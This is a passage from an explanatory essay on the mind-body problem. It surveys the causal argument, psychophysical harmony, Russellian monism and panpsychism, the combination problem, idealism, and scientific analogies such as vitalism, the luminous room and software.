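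The main reply is that two causes of the same effect are objectionable only if they are independent. A bullet and a bolt of lightning are independent, since either could have occurred without the other. But if physicalism is true, N could not have occurred without the pain, so the two are not independent. Property dualists can't give this reply, because they think N could have occurred without the pain. The reply therefore works only if the physical facts necessitate the pain, which proponents of the zombie argument deny.

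Some physicalists go further and say that the pain may be a better candidate for the cause than N. If a pigeon pecks at a crimson tile but would peck at any shade of red, the tile's being red causes the pecking, not its being crimson. Similarly, the cook would still have lifted her hand if slightly different neurons had underlain her pain, but perhaps not if she had felt no pain. On this view, her pain caused the movement, rather than the exact pattern of firing.

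This seems to give up closure, since the movement now has a mental cause instead of a physical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that physicalists can restate closure in terms of laws, as the claim that earlier physical events determine every later physical event, or its probability, regardless of which earlier events we call causes. An independent non-physical cause would still be unnecessary.

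### Why does pain go with avoidance?

The philosophers Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett have recently developed a related puzzle called psychophysical harmony, which Premier Unbelievable describes as the striking coincidence that experiences match bodily states in advantageous ways. For example, burns hurt, and people avoid them. But if psychophysical laws could have paired any feeling with any brain state, a cook who burned her palm might have felt delight while still lifting her hand and saying "ouch".

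If feelings have no effects, natural selection can't explain why they fit our actions. Creatures that avoid burns survive better than creatures that don't, but they would survive equally well whatever they felt. Cutter and Crummett argue that this harmony between feelings and actions is strong evidence for God, who would have a reason to choose laws that produce it.

The puzzle is most obvious for epiphenomenalists, but interactionists face it too. Suppose that pain causes withdrawal only because of a law of nature. If the law had instead made pleasure cause withdrawal, natural selection would have favoured animals that felt pleasure when they were burned. Selection can explain why burns produce a feeling that makes animals withdraw, but not why the feeling that has this effect is unpleasant. An interactionist could answer that pain makes us avoid things because of what it is like, and that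 no law could have made it attractive. But they would then have to give up the idea that any feeling could have gone with any behaviour.

Physicalists who define pain by its causal role have the easiest answer. On their definition, a state that made people seek out burns would not be pain, so there is no coincidence to explain. Identity theorists who don't define pain this way can say that the neural state that makes the cook withdraw is the pain, so it could not have felt like delight. Someone who doubts the identity will still ask why that state feels bad.

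In *The Argument from Psychophysical Harmony*, an interview with Crummett, the host of Counter Apologetics thinks that harmony is a puzzle for nearly every view of the mind. He adds that it may be equally good evidence for explanations without a God, such as natural teleology, the idea that nature tends towards certain ends. Philip Goff, an atheist who debated Crummett on Premier Unbelievable's podcast, also takes the puzzle seriously.

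The argument also depends on how probable each possible set of laws is, and there is no agreed way to assign these probabilities. If simpler laws are more probable, a haphazard pairing of feelings with behaviour would be unlikely, whether or not God exists. But a law that paired pleasure with avoidance and pain with approach looks just as simple as the one we have.

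## Could consciousness belong to a nature of matter that physics does not describe?

Physicalists struggle to explain why the activity in the cook's brain hurts, and dualists have trouble saying how her pain could move her hand. Some philosophers think both sides wrongly assume that physics describes matter completely. If matter also has a nature that physics does not describe, her pain might belong to that nature.

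### What physicists leave out

A physicist would define negative charge by saying that things with it repel each other and attract things with positive charge, and would define positive charge in the same way. To have mass is to resist acceleration and attract other masses. Even taking up space, as Leibniz pointed out, is just keeping other things out of an area. These definitions cover what matter does but not what it is in itself. Similarly, someone could learn all the rules for moving a bishop in chess without finding out whether the bishops in a particular set are wood or ivory.

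In *The Analysis of Matter*, Russell (1927) developed the idea that physics reveals only the structure of the material world. A year later, the astronomer Arthur Eddington argued that physicists know atoms only through pointer readings on their instruments. His own brain was the one exception, because being conscious gave him knowledge of it beyond what instrument readings could provide. He suggested that whatever lies behind other pointer readings might be of a similar nature, though not always fully conscious.

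Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, sets out an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Physicists describe only structure, meaning how things relate to each other and what they tend to do.
2. Anything with a structure must also have an intrinsic nature, just as software needs hardware to run on.
3. The only intrinsic properties we know are felt qualities, such as how a toothache hurts.
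4. We should not suppose that there are unknown properties when known ones would do.
5. Therefore the intrinsic nature of matter consists of felt qualities, or of ingredients that can make them up.

A ball's roundness consists of distances between the ball's parts, so it is structural too. It may look like a counterexample to the third premise because it seems intrinsic and explains why the ball rolls.

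The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. Mørch compares the case with dark matter, which scientists posit only because no known kind of matter explains their observations. But if an electron has experiences, they are unlike any that people have had, so the argument introduces unknown properties after all, though of a familiar general kind. Amy Kind doubts that properties so different from our experiences would count as experiences. The argument also generalises from brains to all matter, but brains are a tiny and unusual sample of it.

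### A reply to dualists and physicalists

The idea has attracted more interest as a solution to the problem of consciousness. According to Russellian monism, a single set of properties underlies both conscious experience and the structure that physicists describe. Philosophers call these properties "quiddities". Mørch prefers to call the view "dual-aspect monism", mainly because that name describes it more directly.

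In *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, Chalmers (2013) argues that this view escapes the zombie argument. When we imagine a zombie, we copy how the particles in a person's body are arranged and how they behave. We don't copy their inner natures, because we have no idea what those are. So we have imagined only a "structural zombie", which might lack consciousness because its particles have different inner natures. This gives us little reason to think that a creature could share both our structure and our inner natures and still feel nothing. Similarly, Mary's black-and-white lessons may have taught her only about structure.

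The view also offers a reply to the causal argument. Suppose the inner nature of negative charge is a very simple experience. That experience then repels other electrons, and the laws of physics describe how. If the cook's pain consists of many such experiences in her brain, it moves her hand through them, just as one billiard ball moves another through the particles that make it up. The pain is the inner nature of those physical causes, so it doesn't compete with them or break any law.

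Robert Howell objects that some other inner nature could have played the same role. Electrons would then have repelled each other just as they do now, so the natures they actually have seem to make no difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism*, one reply is that something can cause an effect even if something else could have caused it instead. For example, an ivory bishop can check a king even though a wooden one could have done the same.

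This shows that inner natures can be causes, but the cook thinks she lifted her hand because of how the pain felt. If a delightful feeling could have played the same role, how the pain felt still seems irrelevant to what she did, and the puzzle of psychophysical harmony returns. Some Russellian monists therefore deny that inner natures could be swapped. Mørch suggests that we experience causal power only in our own agency and motivation, and that powers of this kind could explain why feelings fit the accompanying behaviour.

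### Conscious, proto-conscious or neutral?

Russellian monists disagree about what the inner natures are. Panpsychists think they are experiences. Most panpsychists think the particles in tables and rocks are conscious, but not the tables and rocks themselves. Chalmers expects a quark's experience to be much simpler than an experience of red. Many people find panpsychism incredible, but some philosophers have come to accept it. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism*, Tye (2023) writes that his conversion bothered him for quite a while.

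Galen Strawson argues for panpsychism by claiming that experience could not arise from wholly non-conscious ingredients, because nothing about them would make it understandable that they produced it. Panprotopsychists disagree. They think the inner natures of matter are not conscious by themselves but make up consciousness when arranged in the right way. Ordinary physicalists say something similar about neurons, so Chalmers also requires that the ingredients not be structural and that someone who fully understood them be able to work out what experiences they make up.

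Critics reply that Mary could learn everything about these ingredients too and still not know what red looks like. Torin Alter answers that perhaps nobody could fully describe them in black-and-white lessons. He may be right, but panprotopsychists usually can't say what the ingredients are, so they have described what would solve the problem but not yet offered a solution.

Neutral monists think the basic properties are neither mental nor physical but underlie both. Ernst Mach, William James and Russell all held versions of this view. Sam Coleman defends a version called panqualityism, in which the basic properties are qualities like those we experience, but can exist without anyone experiencing them. There could be redness, for example, that nobody sees. On this view, a person becomes aware of such a quality when it plays the right role in their brain.

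It is hard to imagine what an unseen redness would be. Chalmers also objects that we can conceive of an "awareness zombie", a creature in which all the qualities play the right roles but which is aware of none of them. *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism* defends panqualityism against this objection. But if awareness is just a matter of playing a role, panqualityists face the same objections as functionalists.

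### Is Russellian monism a kind of physicalism?

If a toothache consists of the inner natures of particles, whether it is physical depends on what "physical" means. Chalmers distinguishes a narrow sense, which covers only the roles that physicists describe, from a broad sense, which also covers whatever fills those roles. Russellian monism is physicalist only in the broad sense, and Chalmers thinks the choice between the two senses is mostly a matter of terminology.

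If "physical" means "not fundamentally mental", panpsychism is not physicalist, but some forms of panprotopsychism could be. Mørch uses a stricter definition that also excludes proto-conscious properties, so she counts both views as non-physicalist.

Physicalists who accept inner natures still have to say what a physical one would be like. One candidate is solidity as John Locke understood it, the property that keeps two bodies from occupying the same place. But Mary could presumably understand solidity before leaving her room, so it wouldn't explain what she learns when she sees red.

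Kind objects that Russellian monism doesn't settle the main question. Panpsychists think consciousness is a basic feature of the world and panprotopsychists think it isn't, which is much the same dispute as the one between dualists and physicalists. She is right, but Russellian monism does offer a way to accept both that structure alone doesn't guarantee consciousness and that experiences move our bodies without breaking physical laws.

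### The combination problem

If every particle in the cook's brain has its own simple experience, panpsychists must explain how these add up to one person's pain. James raised this difficulty in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). If you give each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence, nobody will be conscious of the whole sentence, however close together the men stand and however hard each thinks about his word. James thought the same was true of feelings. If you packed a hundred of them together, each would remain "shut in its own skin". If a hundred-and-first feeling then appeared that belonged to the whole group, nobody could have deduced it from the original hundred.

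In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, Chalmers divides the difficulty into three main problems. One concerns subjects, the beings that have experiences. It seems conceivable that all the particles in the cook's brain have tiny experiences while she has none. Panpsychists who reject physicalism because zombies are conceivable can't easily dismiss this possibility.

Another problem is that physicists recognise only about seventeen kinds of fundamental particle, with a handful of basic properties, but people experience a vast range of colours, sounds and smells. Some Russellian monists reply that experiences may have ingredients we don't notice. For example, a taste can seem simple when it is a mixture of sweet, sour and salty. This is plausible for tastes, but it doesn't explain how the same few ingredients could make up both the smell of coffee and the sound of a bell.

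Experience and brain activity also differ in structure. Someone looking at a clear sky has a smooth, uniform experience of blue, while the brain activity involved is spread over a huge number of separate particles. If the experience is the inner nature of that activity, the two should have the same structure. Chalmers considers this one of the more powerful objections to panpsychism.

Philip Goff responds to the problem of subjects by proposing that relations have inner natures too. The inner nature of some physical relation might be "co-consciousness", the relation between two experiences that someone has together, such as seeing red and blue at once. Particles in that relation would share a single experience. But a suitable relation is hard to find. If it were a basic one, such as distance, any collection of particles would be conscious, including half a rock and some of the air around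 it.

Mørch and William Seager have proposed that simple experiences fuse into one that replaces them, as small drops of water run together into a large one. If the experiences of particles in a brain fused this way, the resulting experience could take over their causal role, and no separate subjects would be left to combine. But the particles themselves don't seem to merge. Quantum-entangled particles do in a sense form a single system, but there is no evidence of stable entanglement across a whole brain.

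Mørch suggests that integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness from neuroscience, might help explain when experiences fuse. According to the theory, a system is conscious if its parts constrain one another more strongly, by a mathematical measure, than the parts of any overlapping system do. If a whole brain scores higher than its particles, only the brain is conscious. The particles' experiences could then fuse without the particles disappearing, but the theory is controversial.

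Other panpsychists accept that the experiences of particles don't add up to ours, and propose that they cause ours instead, through laws of nature. Goff, in *Against Constitutive Russellian Monism*, favours a view of this kind. It avoids the combination problem, but it makes the cook's pain something additional to the particles in her brain. If those particles are already enough to move her hand, her pain seems to play no part in moving it, which is the problem panpsychism was supposed to solve.

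Goff has also defended cosmopsychism, the view that the universe as a whole is conscious and our minds are parts or aspects of its mind. Cosmopsychists don't have to explain how small minds make up a large one, but they do have to explain how a large mind could contain small ones, which many philosophers find just as hard.

Mendelovici, in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, points out that every theory has to explain how a person's experiences form a unified whole. She suggests that we don't yet know some key facts about how experiences combine, which gives panpsychists a reason not to abandon their view. But physicalists can say the same about how neurons give rise to experience. If ignorance is an acceptable excuse, panpsychism loses much of its advantage over physicalism.

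### Does structure need anything underneath?

All forms of Russellian monism assume that matter has an inner nature. Ontic structural realists, such as James Ladyman and Don Ross, think the physical world consists entirely of structure. Dispositionalists think basic physical properties are only tendencies to behave in certain ways. On their view, an electron's charge is just its tendency to attract and repel, and nothing further underlies or explains that tendency.

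Russell mocked this kind of view by saying that everything in the world would "merely be each others' washing", as if the people of a village lived entirely by doing one another's laundry. A more careful objection is that pure structure is just mathematics. Mathematicians can describe a structure exactly like our universe's without creating a universe, so something must distinguish the physical world from the description. The physicist Max Tegmark holds that there is no difference, and that every mathematically possible universe exists.

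Structuralists more often reply that physical relations, unlike mathematical ones, are causal. Mørch thinks this makes causation mysterious unless we understand it through our own experience of acting. But an unexplained causal power in an electron is not obviously more mysterious than an experience in one.

Chalmers admits that inner natures may not exist, though he finds no clear evidence against them. Russellian monists could say that matter happens to have an inner nature even though it doesn't need one. But that would weaken their reply to the causal argument, because if structure alone could have moved the cook's hand, the experience underneath it seems unnecessary.

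### Idealism

Idealists think matter depends on mind. In George Berkeley's idealism, the best-known version, a tree is only a collection of perceptions. The tree doesn't vanish when everyone looks away, because God still perceives it. John Stuart Mill tried to do without God by treating physical objects as permanent possibilities of sensation. On his view, the tree exists because anyone who looked in the right direction would see it.

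In *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, Chalmers objects that views like Mill's leave the order in our experience unexplained. A table looks slightly different from each side, and it will look much the same tomorrow. The obvious explanation is that a single table causes all these experiences, but Mill can't say this if the table is just the possibility of having them.

Chalmers thinks another kind of idealism is more promising. On this view, tables and trees exist whether or not anyone perceives them, but they consist of experiences related to one another as physicists describe. This is a form of panpsychism in which everything is mental. But space and causation would then have to be mental too, and it is hard to see how the distance between two particles could follow from what each of them feels.

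Distances may be easier to explain if everything exists within one cosmic mind, since they could then be relations between parts of its experience. James's transmission theory suited this picture. But cosmic idealists, like cosmopsychists, have to explain how one mind could contain many people who can't feel each other's pains.

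## Which other comparisons from science bear on the question?

Panpsychists and idealists would change our picture of all matter. Many property dualists think a smaller change is enough, and compare it with one that physicists made in the 19th century. Physicalists mostly compare consciousness with things that people once thought physics and chemistry could never explain. Like the radio analogy, these comparisons can show that a relation is possible, but not that brains and experiences are related in that way.

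### Electromagnetism

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers compares conscious experience to electric charge. He notes that physicists could not explain electromagnetic effects by the mechanical processes in their existing theories, so James Clerk Maxwell and others accepted electric charge and electromagnetic forces as basic. They stopped trying to explain charge by anything simpler and looked for the laws that connect it with everything else. Chalmers proposes that scientists treat experience in the same way, as a basic feature of the world alongside mass, charge and space-time.

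The comparison with charge is a good answer to anyone who thinks it unscientific to add a basic property. But physicists count charge as physical, and physicalists object to new basic properties only if they are mental. A property dualist still has to show that experience is basic.

The main objection is that physicists accepted charge because it explains how things move. Without it, they would make false predictions about balloons and compass needles. But Chalmers's psychophysical laws make no difference to predictions about movement. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, Dennett complains that physicists had independent evidence for their basic properties and that Chalmers has none. He compares Chalmers's proposal with "cutism", an imaginary theory that adds cuteness to mass and charge because some things are just plain cute. A cutist could claim to imagine someone who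 functions exactly like a cute person but isn't cute.

Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, replies that experience, such as a toothache, is itself one of the things that need explaining, and nobody postulates it to explain something else. He adds that physicists have no independent evidence for space and time either, since all the evidence for them is already about where and when things happen. Cuteness is different, he argues, because once we have explained how cute people look and behave, and our experience of them as cute, nothing is left to explain.

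This is a good reason to believe that toothaches exist, but not that they are basic. Physicists could point to the failure of mechanical explanations of electromagnetism, and also to the exact predictions of Maxwell's equations, including the speed of light. Property dualists argue that physical explanations of consciousness fail, but they have no psychophysical law that has made a comparable prediction. Interactionists could claim a closer parallel, because they think pain helps explain how things move, but nobody has found the effect on the brain that they predict.

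### Life

Vitalists held that living things need something beyond ordinary physics and chemistry, and biologists gradually stopped believing this. Dennett imagines a vitalist who tells molecular biologists that growth, reproduction and self-repair are the easy problems, and the hard problem is life itself. The vitalist claims he can imagine something that does all these things but isn't alive. Dennett thinks this is a failure of imagination, and that people who believe in a hard problem of consciousness make the same mistake. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (2018) he still expected research to dissolve the problem.

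Chalmers replies that real vitalists doubted only whether a physical system could do such things as reproduce or adapt to its surroundings. They had no reason to doubt it once biochemists found the mechanisms, because all that needed explaining about life was how it performs these functions. He thinks consciousness is different because the hard problem is not about function.

Vitalists' views are hard to generalise about. Normandin and Wolfe (2013), in *Vitalism and the Scientific Image in Post-Enlightenment Life Science, 1800–2010*, point out that "vitalism" has changed its meaning over time. LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, distinguishes seven vitalist claims, and the ones biologists refuted mostly fit Chalmers's account.

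One of these claims was that only living tissue can produce organic chemicals. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea in a laboratory, though one of his ingredients came from an animal's horn. The chemist Jöns Jakob Berzelius answered that urea must not be fully organic. In 1845 Hermann Kolbe made acetic acid from entirely inorganic materials, and other chemists followed. Another claim was that no mechanism could control how an embryo develops. Hans Driesch came to this view after he separated the two cells of a dividing sea urchin egg in 1891 and each grew into a whole animal. These disputes were about which mechanisms operate in living things, and experiments could settle them.

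Physicalists can answer that some vitalists did think life was more than its functions. *Vitalism and Teleology in the Natural Philosophy of Nehemiah Grew* (Garrett 2003) describes how Grew, a naturalist, argued in 1701 that life itself is incorporeal, which is a claim about what life is and not just about what mechanisms can do. *The Hornswoggle Problem* (Churchland 1996) recalls a high school biology teacher who could not imagine how living things could come from dead molecules and concluded that biology and chemistry could never explain it. Perhaps the only reason it seems obvious that life is a matter of function is that we now know how the functions work. If so, people who understood the brain much better might find it equally obvious that pain is nothing more than its functions. *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness* (Garrett 2006) also defends the comparison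 against Chalmers.

Grew is a counterexample to the claim that no vitalist believed in a hard problem of life, but his problem may not have been separate from the problem of consciousness. According to LaPorte, 18th-century vitalists attributed everything in life and mind to the same life spirit, and vitalists were still citing sensation as evidence for their view in the 1930s. Biologists left that argument to philosophers without finding a mechanism that answered it, and philosophers now call people who accept it dualists.

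The history of vitalism is therefore a reason to be less confident about what an explanation of consciousness must include, but only a weak reason to expect that biologists will provide one. The comparison helps functionalists and illusionists most, since they think that explaining what a mind does leaves nothing else to explain. An identity theorist who doesn't define pain by its causal role can't use the comparison as directly.

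### The luminous room

Physicalists have a more specific story about how intuition can mislead us. Churchland and Churchland (1990) invented it in *Could a Machine Think?* to answer an argument by John Searle about computers, but it also bears on dualism.

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle imagines himself in a room, matching Chinese symbols by shape and following a rule book written in English. People outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, although he understands no Chinese. He concludes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, so running a program is not enough for having a mind.

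The Churchlands constructed a parallel argument, which someone might have used against Maxwell after he suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves do not constitute luminance and are not enough for it.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism do not constitute light and are not enough for it.

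The critic supports the third step with the example of a man in a dark room who pumps a bar magnet up and down. If Maxwell is right, the magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be bright, but it stays pitch-black.

The magnet sends out waves of the same basic kind as light, but the man moves it too slowly by a factor of about 10^15. If he pumps once a second, each wave is about 300,000 kilometres long, compared with about half a thousandth of a millimetre for green light. The waves are also extremely weak, so no human eye could detect them. In the 1860s, people would have laughed at Maxwell for saying that the room was full of light. The Churchlands think he could only have insisted that the third step begs the question, that the dark room proves nothing, and that physicists needed to find out whether electromagnetic waves behave exactly as light does.

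The story shows that looking at a magnet and seeing no light doesn't tell us what light is. A surgeon who looks at a working brain and sees nothing like pain has equally little evidence that pain isn't brain activity. Patricia Churchland argues that being unable to imagine an explanation is a fact about us, not about the thing we want to explain.

Searle replies that electromagnetic waves have physical effects, whereas symbols considered purely as symbols have no physical powers to discover. This may defend his argument about programs, but it doesn't help dualists, because neurons do have physical powers, and Searle himself thinks they cause consciousness.

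Paul Churchland developed the comparison in a 1996 article, in which an imaginary critic of Maxwell claims to conceive of a universe physically just like ours but completely dark. In a reply that dualists can use, Chalmers says that this makes sense only if "dark" means that nobody there has the experience of seeing. The critic would then be right that the theory of light leaves something out, but the missing part is consciousness. Everything else about light, such as how it travels and what it does to eyes, follows from the physics.

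Maxwell could explain his critic's mistake by distinguishing light from the sensation it causes, since light can fill a room without anyone seeing it. But Kripke's contrast between heat and pain also holds between light and pain, so physicalists need a different explanation for the corresponding intuition about pain, such as the one based on phenomenal concepts.

Chalmers also denies that he argues from a failure of imagination. He argues instead that physical theories explain only structure and function, and that experience is something more. The luminous room doesn't refute this argument, but it is a reason to be cautious about the second claim, which many people accept because it seems obvious.

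### Statues and software

Some comparisons help physicalists in a different way, by showing what is wrong with this short argument for dualism:

1. A pain is not identical with the neural activity that underlies it.
2. If something is not identical with the physical thing that underlies it, it is not physical.
3. Therefore a pain is not physical.

Suppose a sculptor buys a lump of clay on Monday, shapes it into a horse on Tuesday and squashes it flat on Wednesday. The clay existed before the statue and outlasted it, so it seems they can't be the same thing. But the sculptor added nothing non-physical on Tuesday. If the clay weighs two kilograms, so does the statue, and together they weigh two kilograms, not four. The clay constitutes the statue without being identical with it, so the second premise is false.

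Some philosophers say that there is only the clay, and that we call it a statue while it has a certain shape. Software is a better example for anyone who agrees with them. A chess program can run on a phone and a laptop and survive the loss of either, so it isn't identical with either machine. Yet an exact physical copy of the laptop would also run the program, with no extra ingredient.

Functionalists often compare the mind with software. In the introduction to *The Mind's I* (1981), Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett describe an emerging view of the mind as a program that doesn't depend on any particular physical embodiment. Searle, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books, calls this kind of view a leftover form of dualism because it makes the mind independent of the brain. But a program that can run on many machines still needs a machine to run. In the abstract, a program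 is perhaps no more physical than a number or a novel, but running it is a physical event. A toothache would correspond to the running of the program, because it happens to a particular person at a particular time.

The 19th-century physiologist Claude Bernard called himself a "physical vitalist". According to LaPorte, he thought that biology has its own problems and point of view, but that physics and chemistry determine what happens in the body. Many biologists still hold a similar view. Courtship and hibernation are not concepts in chemistry, but animals that court and hibernate consist entirely of ordinary matter.

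These examples refute the second premise, but they don't show that pain is physical. If you knew where every grain of clay was and how people used it, you could work out that there was a statue of a horse. Nobody can coherently imagine the same clay, with the same shape and history, but no statue. The zombie argument relies on the claim that pain is different in this respect, rather than on the short argument above, so statues and software don't refute it.

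The comparison with software has another limit. Searle imagines that, while he shuffles his Chinese symbols, he treats them as moves in a chess game, and someone watching through the window takes them for predictions about the stock market. Nothing in the shuffling makes either interpretation the right one. But whether a woman has a toothache doesn't depend on how anyone else interprets what is going on in her head. A functionalist can answer that causes and effects fix the relevant states, just as a vending machine that needs five more cents is in that state however anyone interprets it.

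The table lists the main comparisons in the debate, including the radio.

| Comparison | Relation it illustrates | Position it serves | Where the likeness to consciousness ends or is in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio and broadcast | Reception of something from outside | Transmission theory | Other instruments can detect radio waves, but nobody has detected a signal that carries consciousness |
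| Coloured glass and sunlight | Filtering of something that already exists | Transmission theory | We can see sunlight without the glass |
| Electromagnetism | A new basic property with its own laws | Property dualism | Charge explains how things move |
| Fairy who lights the lamp | A hidden cause that explains nothing further | Physicalism, against the receiver theory | We know how a current lights a lamp, but not how neural firing could hurt |
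| Lightning and electrical discharge | Identity | Identity theory | Physicists could ignore how the flash looks |
| Heat and molecular motion, water and H2O | Identity | Identity theory | Heat and water can exist without anyone feeling or seeing them |
| Life | Explanation by mechanisms that perform functions | Functionalism and illusionism | Experience may be more than function |
| Luminous room | An identity that seems impossible | Physicalism | Light can exist unseen, but pain can't exist unfelt |
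| Software and hardware | One organisation in many materials | Functionalism | What symbols mean may depend on an interpreter, but whether someone is in pain does not |
| Statue and clay | Constitution without identity | Non-reductive physicalism | We can work out from facts about the clay that there is a statue |
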